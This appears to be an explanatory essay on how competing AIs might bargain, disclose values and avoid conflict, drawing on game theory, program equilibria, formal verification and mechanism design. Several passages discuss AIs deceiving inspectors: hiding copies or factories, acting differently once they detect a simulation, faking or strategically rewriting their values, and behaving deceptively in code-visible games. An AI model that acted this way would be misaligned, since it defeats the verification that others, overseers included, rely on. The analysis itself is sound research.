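|---|---|
| Nothing | If no type would gain by misreporting |
| Their whole type or nothing, unconditionally | If unraveling reveals everything, or no type would gain by misreporting |
| Any part of their type, unconditionally | If unraveling reveals everything, or no type would gain by misreporting what stays hidden |
| Their whole type or nothing, on condition of a commitment | Always |

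Suppose two AIs compete for a star in a contest where both spend resources and the larger spender wins. Each privately values the star at somewhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither discloses its value *v*, though it could, and each spends *v*²/2. Together they spend, on average, half of what the star is worth to the winner. With conditional disclosure, the AI that values the star more can take it for almost nothing, and each AI can expect nearly twice the payoff, whatever its *v*.

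### Programs that simulate each other

Computer programs are a natural way to build such devices. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code, and called their equilibria *program equilibria*. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, two players can cooperate by both submitting the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect".

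Exact matching is fragile because two slightly different versions of this program would defect against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. That would be a serious problem for AIs from different developers, let alone different civilisations. One alternative is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, but proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

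Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that, with a small probability *ε*, cooperates without checking what the other program does. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without checking. Every program above it in the chain then copies that cooperation. If *ε* is 0.01, the chain is about 100 programs long on average.

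DiGiovanni and Clifton extended this design to parties with private information. Their program has two decisions to make, and it simulates the other program to make each one:

- It discloses its owner's type if the other program would disclose and would keep the deal. With probability *ε*, it discloses without checking.
- It keeps the deal if the other program discloses and would keep the deal as well. With probability *ε*, it checks only for disclosure.

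If the checks fail, the program punishes the other side. Disclosure has to come first because a program can't carry out its part of the deal until it has the other side's type.

Both programs read the same random numbers, so they skip their checks at the same level of simulation. Neither program can detect which level it is on. If a program could detect that it was in a simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in reality. The design sometimes cuts the simulations short to stop a hostile program from prolonging them forever. As a result, it occasionally punishes a program that would have cooperated.

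Skipping checks gives a deviator a small opening. It can escape punishment only if one of the first two random numbers falls below *ε*, which happens about 2% of the time when *ε* is 0.01. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the most a deviator can gain on average is

*u*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1)

where *u* is the highest payoff that any player could get in the game. At *ε* = 0.01, this equals *u*(1/0.9801 − 1), or about 0.02*u*.

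Lowering *ε* reduces the possible gain but makes the computation longer, because the simulations are certain to stop only when the random numbers fall below *ε* at two levels in a row.

| *ε* | Most a deviator can gain | Average number of levels before two low numbers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235*u* | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.020*u* | about 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.002*u* | about 1,000,000 |

The number of simulations can also double at each level, because every disclosure check requires two more. To avoid this, the programs would have to store and reuse their results, since identical simulations at the same level give the same answer.

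A bound of 2% may be too loose for a merger. If war would destroy only 1% of the prize, an AI might gain more by exploiting the other program than by avoiding war. The AIs would then need a smaller *ε* and much more computation.

Cooper and colleagues studied simulation-based programs for parties without private information. If the programs share random numbers, they can support any feasible outcome that gives every party more than the others could limit it to. Without shared random numbers, they cannot support some of those outcomes.

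Experiments with current AI models have had mixed results. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites studies in which language models played games with visible source code and behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

### Is the program on display the one in charge?

B might show A a peaceful program while a different one controls its factories and weapons. It might also keep a second copy of itself somewhere A doesn't know about, so inspecting the hardware helps only if the inspectors can find all of it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that showing which code governs an agent's behaviour is an obstacle to using their program.

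Dai's proposal for a jointly built successor avoids part of this problem. An inspector verifying an existing AI has to rule out every hidden modification and undisclosed copy, in a system its owner had years to prepare. A new AI has no past in which someone could have tampered with it, and both parties can watch it being assembled and reject any component that either doesn't understand.

Checking the successor shows only that it will pursue the agreed joint utility function. A learns nothing from this check about B's values or strength while the parties are still negotiating the weights.

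The AIs could also use joint construction for disclosure, by building an inspector before they build a successor. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a version of this in which each AI places a copy of itself in a sealed box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what the two devices would do and report only that. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other AI's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

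The box also addresses the objection that code contains secrets. Once A has B's program and can simulate it, A may be able to read B's type directly, even if B's device would not have disclosed it. Another possible solution is a modular design, in which an AI shows the code for its strategy and keeps the code for its private information separate. A third is secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptographic methods to let several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another.

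Secure computation protects the data but doesn't verify that they are true. If B enters false values, the computation will combine them with A's real ones. Likewise, the sealed box works only if B puts in a true copy of itself. The AIs would still need a way to link B's input to the system that controls B's resources.

Dai raised a related difficulty for minds that can't merge but can modify themselves to share a goal. They might ask a trusted third party to verify the changes, but there is no third party when only two groups are left. A machine that both groups build and check could do this instead.

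### Values that are hard to read or too complex to show

Even a true copy may be hard to interpret. A neural network's values may be spread across billions of parameters, not stored in a separate part, so an AI might be unable to reveal them without revealing everything else. Conditional disclosure helps with this problem because the AI can wait until the other side has committed not to exploit what it learns. But the other side must also be able to understand what it receives. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated.

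Simulation partly solves this problem, because A can run B's network without understanding it. That may be enough to find out whether B would keep a particular deal. Finding out how much B values a star is harder, because A would have to observe B's choices in many simulated bargains. If B suspected it was being simulated, it could act as though it valued the star more than it does.

Clifton adds that AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can disclose their values and strength. Early AIs might be unable to scrutinise an opponent's workings or to design a more transparent successor. Even those that could might hesitate, because an AI that spent time and resources on transparency could fall behind a rival that didn't.

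Some types may be too complex to disclose in full at any level of technology, but full disclosure may not be necessary. If A can prove that it values the star at less than 0.6, and B can prove that it values the star at more, they can trade at 0.6 without revealing anything else. For strength, a proven limit on any hidden advantage may be enough. Complexity is a bigger problem when the two values are close, or when war would destroy very little, because the AIs then need more precise evidence to reach an efficient deal, though less is at stake in both cases.

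### Proofs about code and proofs about values

Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property, used to require years of expert work, but by late 2026 AI had made it much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The work, a collaboration with Theorem, also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

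Two rivals could use such proofs without trusting each other. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small verified program can check a proof and reject it if any step is invalid. It therefore doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. B could write both the sealed box's software and the proof that it is secure, and A would only have to check the proof and the statement it proves.

The guarantees are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 specified ways of running the code, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Under those conditions, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. For a sealed box, the AIs would need a more demanding proof that only the agreed result can get out. They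 would also have to confirm that the physical machine behaves like the model.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. A proof covers only its model and its specification, which is the formal statement of what the program should do. Wayne (2026) similarly argues in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that verification requires first having a property to verify.

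Progress in verifying code doesn't carry over directly to verifying values. The claim "This program never writes outside its memory" has a precise mathematical meaning, but there is no agreed way to translate "This network values the large galaxy at 60 and the small one at 40" into statements about the network's parameters, so a proof checker has nothing to check. Interpretability researchers look for signs of a network's goals in its internal activity, but these signs are evidence rather than proof, and an AI that expected an inspection would have a motive to make them misleading.

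An AI with an explicitly written utility function would be easier to verify, and two AIs could choose that design for their successor. They could then prove that its code maximises the agreed weighted sum, provided they could define paperclips and thumbtacks precisely enough. If the successor were another trained network, they would be as uncertain about its values as about each other's.

Strength may be easier to prove than values because much of it is physical. A strong AI can show its weapons to inspectors who can recognise decoys, and a weak AI has nothing comparable to show. During the negotiations, each AI only needs to prove that it has at least a certain amount of strength, because the only useful lie would be to overstate it. At the handover to the successor, each AI must instead prove that it has kept nothing back, and a hidden factory or a spare copy in a distant star system could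 be very hard to rule out.

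## Rewritten values and incompatible commitments

Inspection can establish an AI's current type, but the AI may have chosen that type because it expected the inspection. Inspection also doesn't settle which deal two AIs will reach once they know everything about each other. Conditional disclosure makes many deals possible, and the AIs may aim for different ones.

### Choosing a type before the inspection

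In the earlier example with metal and energy, A raised the value of its bundle from 0.50 to 0.67 by exaggerating how much it cares about metal. Verified disclosure would expose the lie. But if A first rewrites its values so that it actually puts a weight of 0.9 on metal, it passes the inspection and gets the same bundle, which is still worth 0.67 by its old values.

The theorem on conditional disclosure doesn't rule this out, because it takes types as given. If B makes the opposite change, each AI ends up with a bundle worth 0.30 by its old values. The outcome is efficient by their new values, so neither AI would want to undo it.

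An AI would normally protect its goal from change. A paperclip maximiser that considers becoming a thumbtack maximiser will judge the change by how many paperclips would result, and reject it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception, in which an artificial general intelligence (AGI) adopts a new utility function because it expects to do better by its old one as a result. This is likely only if the AGI cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

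When other agents respond to an AI's values themselves, it isn't enough for the AI to keep its old values and act as the rewritten version would. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI would rather fake a change than make one, since a real change sometimes leads it to act against its old goal. Inspection makes faking harder, so it strengthens the motive for a real rewrite.

In the simplest bargaining example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that would rather get nothing than less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents bargaining with each other will get nothing.

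### Negotiators with different goals

An AI can do this without rewriting itself, by building a negotiator with different values and letting it do the bargaining. Economists call this strategic delegation, and a standard example involves two firms that sell the same product.

Suppose each unit costs 3 to make, and the price is 15 minus the total number of units sold. The firms choose their output at the same time. Each owner can tell their manager to maximise either profit or sales revenue. The table gives the profits of firm 1 and firm 2, in that order.

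| | Firm 2 maximises profit | Firm 2 maximises revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 maximises profit | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Firm 1 maximises revenue | 18, 9 | 10, 10 |

A manager who cares only about revenue ignores costs and makes 6 units instead of 4. A rival that knows this cuts its output from 4 to 3. The owner's profit rises from 16 to 18 because the manager isn't trying to maximise it. The rival's owner has the same incentive to hire such a manager, and when both owners do, each earns only 10.

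The strategy works only if the rival can see the manager's instructions and believes that the owner won't secretly change them. Verified disclosure would let AIs meet both conditions. But if B inspects only the negotiator that A sends, it will find values that A chose for the occasion, so B has to inspect A as well.

### Discouraging a rewrite

B could audit A's history and disregard any values that A adopted with the bargain in mind. The audit would need records that A can't forge, that cover every copy of A, and that go back to before A had a reason to rewrite itself. A's sincere testimony isn't enough, because A could be mistaken about its own past. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AGI that has changed its values can't rule out that its earlier self gave it false memories.

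Past behaviour may be better evidence, because an AI that hides a goal has to act against it. An AI spread over many light years would find this pretence especially hard to coordinate. But B would still have to distinguish a strategic rewrite from ordinary learning. An audit would also find no rewrite if developers had trained A from the start to drive a hard bargain.

The AIs could also bargain over the values each had on an earlier date, so that a later rewrite brings no advantage. The date must fall before either AI foresaw the bargain, and they need copies of their networks from that date that neither could have altered since. Two AIs on Earth might have exchanged cryptographic fingerprints of their networks, but AIs from civilisations that had never met could not have. Even with perfect records, an AI whose values have changed for innocent reasons would have to hand everything to a successor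 with goals it no longer shares. It might refuse, because it would decide whether to take part according to its current values.

The simplest way for parties to bargain over their earlier values is to make a deal before those values change. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals made before a possible intelligence explosion, gives another reason to bargain early. In its example, two great powers each have an even chance of gaining 10,000 units of resources, and the loser falls back to 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, this gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would guarantee 5,000. The gain from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. The drawback of an early deal is that the parties bind themselves before they have had time to reflect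 on their values.

B could also rely on the fact that acting on its new values may leave A worse off by its old ones. Suppose that after A has received 0.9 units of metal and 0.5 of energy, it can trade one for the other at equal prices. The rewritten A will swap most of its energy for metal and end up with 1.26 units of metal and 0.14 of energy. By its old values this is worth 0.42, less than the 0.50 it would have had with its values unchanged.

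This deterrent works only if A can't reverse the change after the deal and later faces choices on which its old and new values disagree. Sometimes no such choices arise. In the earlier choice between A's goal, B's goal and a compromise, A had a weight of 0.6 and valued the compromise at 0.8. If A rewrites its values so that the compromise is worth only 0.3, the successor will pursue A's goal alone. Both the old A and the new A rank that goal first, so the rewrite does A no harm afterwards.

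An AI might hide a program that later restores its old values. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for such a program, as would the rewritten AI, since it would no longer want to change back. In a merger, restoring A's values after the handover would achieve nothing unless A had also tampered with the successor.

An agent that adopts new values can also later accept changes that its old values would have ruled out. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by giving each goal half the weight. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. The allies agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has agreed to every step and ended up working against its original goal. It could have prevented this by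 making its new values forbid any later change that was bad by its original ones.

B could refuse to reward values that A chose for the bargain. But if A now really prefers war to an ordinary share, B's refusal leads to war.

### Demands that don't fit together

Two AIs can also fight when neither has rewritten anything and each knows the other's type. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and war would destroy half of a prize worth 100, so each expects 25 from fighting. Each commits to demanding either 60 or 40. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally.

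| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 25, 25 | 60, 40 |
| A demands 40 | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken, in which each side wants to stand firm if the other yields and to yield if the other stands firm. It has two equilibria without randomisation, and in each, one AI gets 60 and the other 40. An AI does better to demand 60 if it thinks its opponent is more than 60% likely to yield. If both AIs put that chance at 70%, both demand 60 and they go to war. Both chose rationally given their beliefs, and neither had private information about values or strength to disclose.

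Clifton concludes that no amount of skill at disclosure or commitment removes this problem, because agents sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to. The ability to commit can even make the problem worse. An AI that visibly locks in a demand of 60 before its opponent has decided can expect the opponent to settle for 40, so each AI has a reason to commit first. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, points to the delay between one side making a commitment and the other verifying it. During that delay, both AIs might lock in 60.

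An opponent has good reason to demand more if it expects A to drop its demand for 60 on learning that the opponent has made an incompatible commitment. A may therefore prefer a commitment it can't revoke, even though a revocable one seems safer.

Programs that read each other's code can fail in the same way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Each side has its own favourite time slot, and both prefer a third slot to no meeting. The owners must choose their programs before the programs can read each other. Each owner thinks the other has probably sent a program that insists on its own slot unless it meets a program that never yields. The best reply is to send a program that never yields, so both do, and the meeting doesn't take place.

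### Agents with different standards of fairness

With a shared standard of fairness, the AIs would know which deal to aim for. In the 60–40 game, the symmetry suggests an equal split. When the AIs' positions differ, reasonable standards can conflict.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two agents have to choose the same option. One option is worth 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the other is worth 2 to each. A utilitarian standard favours the first option because its total is higher, while an egalitarian standard favours the second because the worse-off agent gets more. John Nash's standard, which maximises the product of the two agents' payoffs, favours a coin toss between the options, worth 3 to the first agent and 1.5 to the second on average. Agents merging their objectives could disagree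 in the same way about how much weight to give each objective.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained by methods designed to produce cooperation typically cooperated with partners they had never met. In games with several reasonable compromises, performance fell slightly when both agents followed the same standard for choosing among them and sharply when they followed different ones. In one game, some agents mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished it. The agents had full knowledge of each other's rewards, so hidden values can't explain the failures.

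Agents did better if they accepted several standards and switched when they noticed a disagreement. In the simpler of the two bargaining games, coordination failed only when the agents' lists of acceptable standards had nothing in common. But an agent that accepts both the utilitarian standard and one that penalises inequality will follow the second whenever its partner accepts nothing else. An AI that expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to be rigid, as in the game of Chicken.

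### Safe Pareto improvements

If two AIs can't agree on who should yield, they may still be able to make a clash less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than it would have been, whatever demands they would have made.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that dispute an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative and can't predict what that representative will do. If both send an army to claim the desert, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both keep their armies at home for defence, each country gets 1.

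The countries could instead tell their representatives to raise no army and to choose only whether to send an unarmed leader to claim the desert. A clash between two unarmed leaders is harmless and worth 1 to each country, but the countries tell their representatives to treat it as worth −3. The representatives then face the same payoffs as in the armed game and should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to war, the result is now a harmless clash, and every other outcome has the same value as before.

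The argument assumes that the representatives ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and payoff scale. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely war was or who would have yielded. Each country's instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, since an unarmed country would otherwise be easy to invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other can support any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, if the original way of playing gives each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

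As in strategic delegation, each side gives its negotiator values it doesn't hold itself, but here the change brings neither side a larger share. An earlier proposal by Raub, based on work by Sen, also used altered preferences to secure cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player tells its representative to prefer cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium.

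In the 60–40 game, the AIs could send negotiators that treat a clash as worth 25 to each side and have the successor settle any clash by a fair lottery worth 50 to each. If the negotiators play the equilibrium in which each demands 60 with probability 0.4, they clash 16% of the time, and settling those clashes by lottery raises each AI's average payoff from 46 to 50.

The negotiators have to keep bargaining as though war were still very destructive. Suppose the AIs make war much less destructive, so that it is worth 45 to each side, and the negotiators take this into account. Demanding 60 is then better whatever the other side does, so both demand it, they always fight, and each gets 45 instead of 46.

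For this reason, an AI will want assurance that joining the scheme won't lead its opponent to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition. Under the weaker one, an AI makes the same demand whether or not its opponent joins. Under the stronger one, that demand must also match what the AI would have demanded if it had known the opponent wouldn't join. An AI that always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% had it known this, meets the weaker condition and fails the stronger one. Researchers haven't settled whether the stronger condition is necessary.

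### When each side has its own expectations

Oesterheld and Conitzer's countries assign no probabilities to what their representatives will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether parties that do assign probabilities, and maximise expected utility, would still choose a safe Pareto improvement. The parties' programs make their usual demands, check whether the result would be inefficient, and if so propose something better for both. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise the original demands stand.

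The Center on Long-Term Risk applies this to two agents negotiating over a successor's values. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands but agree that if the talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. They still fight, but both do better than if the device were triggered.

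DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party expects to do at least as well if it uses a program that can renegotiate. The main assumption is that nobody punishes a party for being willing to renegotiate.

The parties might still propose different improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. To reduce this risk, each program can announce a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on what the other would accept. Under similar assumptions, each party then gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. A party can safely agree to this fallback because its opponent gets no more from it than from conceding everything. In the scheduling example, the assistants would at least meet in the third slot.

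The strength of this guarantee depends on the game. If 60 and 40 are the only possible demands, the lowest efficient payoff is 40, well above the 25 each AI gets from war. If the AIs can demand anything up to 100, the lowest efficient payoff is 0, so the guarantee adds nothing beyond what they would get by fighting. The guarantee is most useful when a clash would be worse than total surrender, as it might be with a doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that rational parties may fail to do better than this minimum.

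Their proofs assume that the parties choose their programs simultaneously, can read each other's code exactly, and know each other's payoffs. They expect that conditional disclosure could extend the approach to private information, but they leave this to future work. The Center on Long-Term Risk questions the assumption that nobody punishes willingness to renegotiate. An opponent might bargain harder against anyone who uses such programs, without examining the details. The published program also offers its fallback to opponents that bargain more aggressively, so aggressive bargaining carries little risk for them.

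Research from 2025 relaxes some of the other requirements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that the other side can check afterwards from what happened, such as a promise not to use certain weapons. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the comparison to more games, including those created by different mechanisms. This makes it possible to show that one mechanism is better for everyone than another without assuming which equilibrium the parties will play in either.

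None of this work determines how the parties should divide the gains. If A would have received 60 and B 40, a safe Pareto improvement does not change that split, because any change would leave one of them worse off.

The remedies for rewritten values and for incompatible demands can also interfere with each other. One proposed safe Pareto improvement is a *surrogate goal*, which an AI adds to its own or its successor's values so that opponents will threaten the new goal rather than the original. In an example from Clifton, the AI might treat a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat to what it really cares about, so nothing of value is lost if the threat is carried out. But an auditor looking for values that an AI adopted before a negotiation would find the surrogate goal. Developers might also forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk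 warns that this rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to approve the change.

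## How much value is lost when the theorems apply

The impossibility theorems rule out perfect efficiency, but a deal that falls short of it can be worth nearly as much. The size of the loss depends on what each party believes about the other, how many issues they settle together, and how many parties have to agree.

### The best mechanism for evenly spread values

When A owns a star and both AIs' values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 1, perfectly efficient trade would need a subsidy as large as the average gain from trade, which is 1/6. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile transfers must fail.

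Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out which transfers to give up. Under their test, B's value must exceed A's by at least 1/2 on average when the star changes hands, but the average under efficient trade is only 1/3. Dropping the transfers that create the least value raises the average with the smallest loss, so the mechanism should transfer the star only if B's value exceeds A's by at least some minimum gap *g*. Small gaps are more common than large ones, and the average of the gaps above *g* is *g* + (1 − *g*)/3. This equals 1/2 when *g* is 1/4.

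The expected gain is then

∫ *t*(1 − *t*) d*t*, from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

This is about 84% of 1/6. The mechanism blocks 7 of every 16 worthwhile transfers, but those would have created an average value of only about 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the transfers that go ahead.

For other distributions, the best mechanism usually transfers the star when

*v*₂ − *α*(1 − *F*₂(*v*₂))/*f*₂(*v*₂) > *v*₁ + *αF*₁(*v*₁)/*f*₁(*v*₁)

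This is the efficient rule when *α* is 0, and it compares the two virtual values when *α* is 1. The best mechanism uses the smallest *α* that avoids a subsidy, which is 1/3 in the example. This method works whenever each party's virtual value rises with its actual value.

### Splitting the difference

The AIs can get 84% with a simple protocol. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a game in which both sides name a price at the same time. If B's price is at least as high as A's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise A keeps the star. In one equilibrium, A asks for (2/3)*v*₁ + 1/4 and B offers (2/3)*v*₂ + 1/12.

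To see why A does this, suppose B follows its part of the equilibrium, so its offers are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If A raises its price *a* slightly, it gains half the increase on every sale it still makes, but loses the sales to Bs that would have offered exactly *a*, each worth *a* − *v*₁ to A. The gain and loss balance when (3/4 − *a*)/2 = *a* − *v*₁, which gives A's formula. The same reasoning gives B's.

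Neither side reports its value honestly. If the star is worth 0.4 to A and 0.7 to B, A asks for about 0.52 and B offers 0.55, so they trade at about 0.53. If it is worth only 0.6 to B, B offers about 0.48 and they don't trade. In general, B's offer reaches A's asking price exactly when *v*₂ − *v*₁ is at least 1/4, so the game produces the same transfers as the best honest mechanism.

After a failed deal, the AIs could work out each other's values from the two offers and see that a trade would benefit both. They have to be committed to walking away even then, as with trade at a fixed rate. They also have to settle on this equilibrium. In another one, A always asks for 1 and B always offers 0, so they never trade.

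Simpler rules do almost as well here. A fixed price of 0.5 produces an average gain of 1/8, or 75% of what is possible. The *random-offerer mechanism*, in which a coin toss decides which side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, produces the same average gain.

### Guarantees for other distributions

Evenly spread values might be an unusually easy case, so researchers have looked for a share of the gains that a mechanism can guarantee whatever the distributions are. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved the first such guarantee in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2021), showing that the random-offerer mechanism always captures at least 1/8.23 of the possible gains, or about 12%. Later work raised this to 1/*e*, about 37%, according to *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026). The mechanism's exact guarantee is still unknown, but it is no higher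 than about 46%, because Jo constructed cases in which the mechanism captures only that share, according to *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026).

Liu and colleagues settled the question for the best possible mechanism by proving a guarantee of 50%. Before their proof, the answer could have been anywhere from about 32% to 74%.

| Mechanism | Share of gains with evenly spread values | Share guaranteed for any independent values |
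|---|---|---|
| Best mechanism in which honesty is best on average | 84% | 50% |
| Random offerer | 75% | Between 37% and 46% |
| Best fixed price | 75% | None |

Liu and colleagues also found distributions for which even the best mechanism captures only half of the possible gains. In these, B nearly always values the star at close to 0 and A nearly always values it at close to 1, so a worthwhile trade is very unlikely and the expected gains are tiny to begin with. In a closely related family of distributions, trade is just as unlikely, but the best mechanism captures almost all of the gains.

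Some papers report much higher percentages because they count the star's whole value, including what it is worth to A without a trade. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026) reports that, by this measure, the best mechanism always secures at least about 89% of the highest possible total. But when values are evenly spread, A keeping the star already yields three quarters of that total. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) calculates that in this case a mechanism that secures 90% of the total captures only 60% of the gains from trade.

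The 50% guarantee assumes that the two values are independent, that both sides value money linearly, and that the designer knows both distributions. If the values are correlated, no mechanism that balances its budget exactly can guarantee a fixed share of the gains. Liu and colleagues describe the best mechanisms as often complex and brittle because they rely on exact knowledge of the distributions.

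Two AIs that distrust their beliefs about each other might prefer a strategy-proof mechanism, but they would lose the guarantee, because no strategy-proof mechanism can secure any fixed share of the gains without a subsidy. If the budget must balance, the only strategy-proof and voluntary mechanisms are fixed prices and lotteries over them. A fixed price allows a trade only when it lies between the two values, so if the worthwhile trades are scattered over many price ranges that don't overlap, any one price allows few of them. Babaioff and colleagues found that a randomised mechanism can sometimes do far better by charging B more than it pays A and destroying the difference.

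### Losses when strength is hidden

The average loss can also be small when refusal means war. In the earlier example of strong and weak AIs, a war that would destroy 20% of the prize breaks out one time in seven under the best mechanism, so the AIs lose about 3% of the prize on average. Less destructive wars break out more often, and the average loss peaks at about 6.5% of the prize, when war would destroy about 13%. In Bester and Wärneryd's example with four levels of strength, a war that would destroy 20% of the prize breaks out 41% of the time, so the average loss is about 8%.

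These averages cover only the two AIs. A war could do far more damage to bystanders, whose losses don't appear in the calculation and give neither AI a reason to compromise.

### Settling many issues together

A merger would settle many issues at once, which makes it harder for the AIs to exaggerate how much each one matters to them. An AI can plausibly claim that one star matters enormously to it, but not that every star does.

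*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) turned this idea into a general mechanism. Each party reports its preferences on every issue but has a quota for each possible report, based on how often those preferences are expected to occur. The mechanism then treats the reports as true.

The extended version of *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004) includes a voting example that also applies to stars. Suppose A and B both want two stars, and each star is worth either 1 or 2 to each AI, with equal probability. Each star should go to whichever AI values it more. If they settle the stars separately, both always claim 2 and toss a coin, so when their values differ, the star goes to the wrong AI half the time. If each AI must instead claim 2 for one star and 1 for the other, it does best to claim 2 for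 the star it values more. When their values differ, the star then goes to the wrong AI only a quarter of the time, and the AIs need no money to do this.

With more issues, errors become even rarer. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, a seller's value for each item is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer's is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely. Efficient trade in a single item would require a subsidy. With 500 items, each party must report each of its five possible values exactly 100 times. Its true values will usually be close to this pattern, so it can report most of them truthfully.

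A party could still lie by swapping reports, for example by overstating its value for one item and understating it for another. Such a swap doesn't change how often it makes each report, so on average it doesn't affect the other party. If the swap benefited the liar, a rule with the swap built in would be better for the liar and no worse for the other party. But the original rule was efficient on average across all types, so the swap can't benefit the liar.

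Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the share of value lost shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of issues. Quadrupling the number of issues roughly halves this bound. Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version for bargaining in which the loss shrinks exponentially. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), corrected the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the main theorem still holds.

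The parties can keep the right to refuse, but only for the whole package. A seller that happens to value nearly all of its items highly would lose under the quotas and could walk away. Such a case becomes very unlikely as the number of issues grows, provided each party expects to gain from the target rule. If parties could refuse item by item, they could lie selectively and then withdraw from the trades that turned out badly. A merger fits the whole-package requirement well, since an AI either hands over everything or doesn't merge.

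Other assumptions fit less well. The issues must be independent of each other and similar in importance, and the parties must know how often each preference occurs. Suppose B believes that 20% of stars are valuable to A, but the true figure is 40%. The quota then forces A to understate its value for half of its valuable stars. B may not know A's overall pattern of values well enough to set the quota correctly. Linking also does little about hidden strength, because an AI's strength is a single fact that affects every part of the bargain. Quotas are therefore most useful for working out which resources each AI wants most, once the AIs have agreed on how large a share each should get.

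### Adding more parties

In ordinary markets, more participants usually mean smaller losses. In 1994, Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams studied a version of the split-the-difference game with many buyers and sellers. With *m* traders on each side, each trader misstates its value by an amount of order 1/*m*, and the share of the gains from trade that is lost is of order 1/*m*². A trader in a large market has little reason to exaggerate, because it would probably lose its trade to a competitor and could hardly move the price.

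Adding parties has the opposite effect when everyone must accept the same outcome. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that requires unanimous agreement. They proved that, under mild conditions, the chance of an efficient "yes" falls to zero as the number of parties grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

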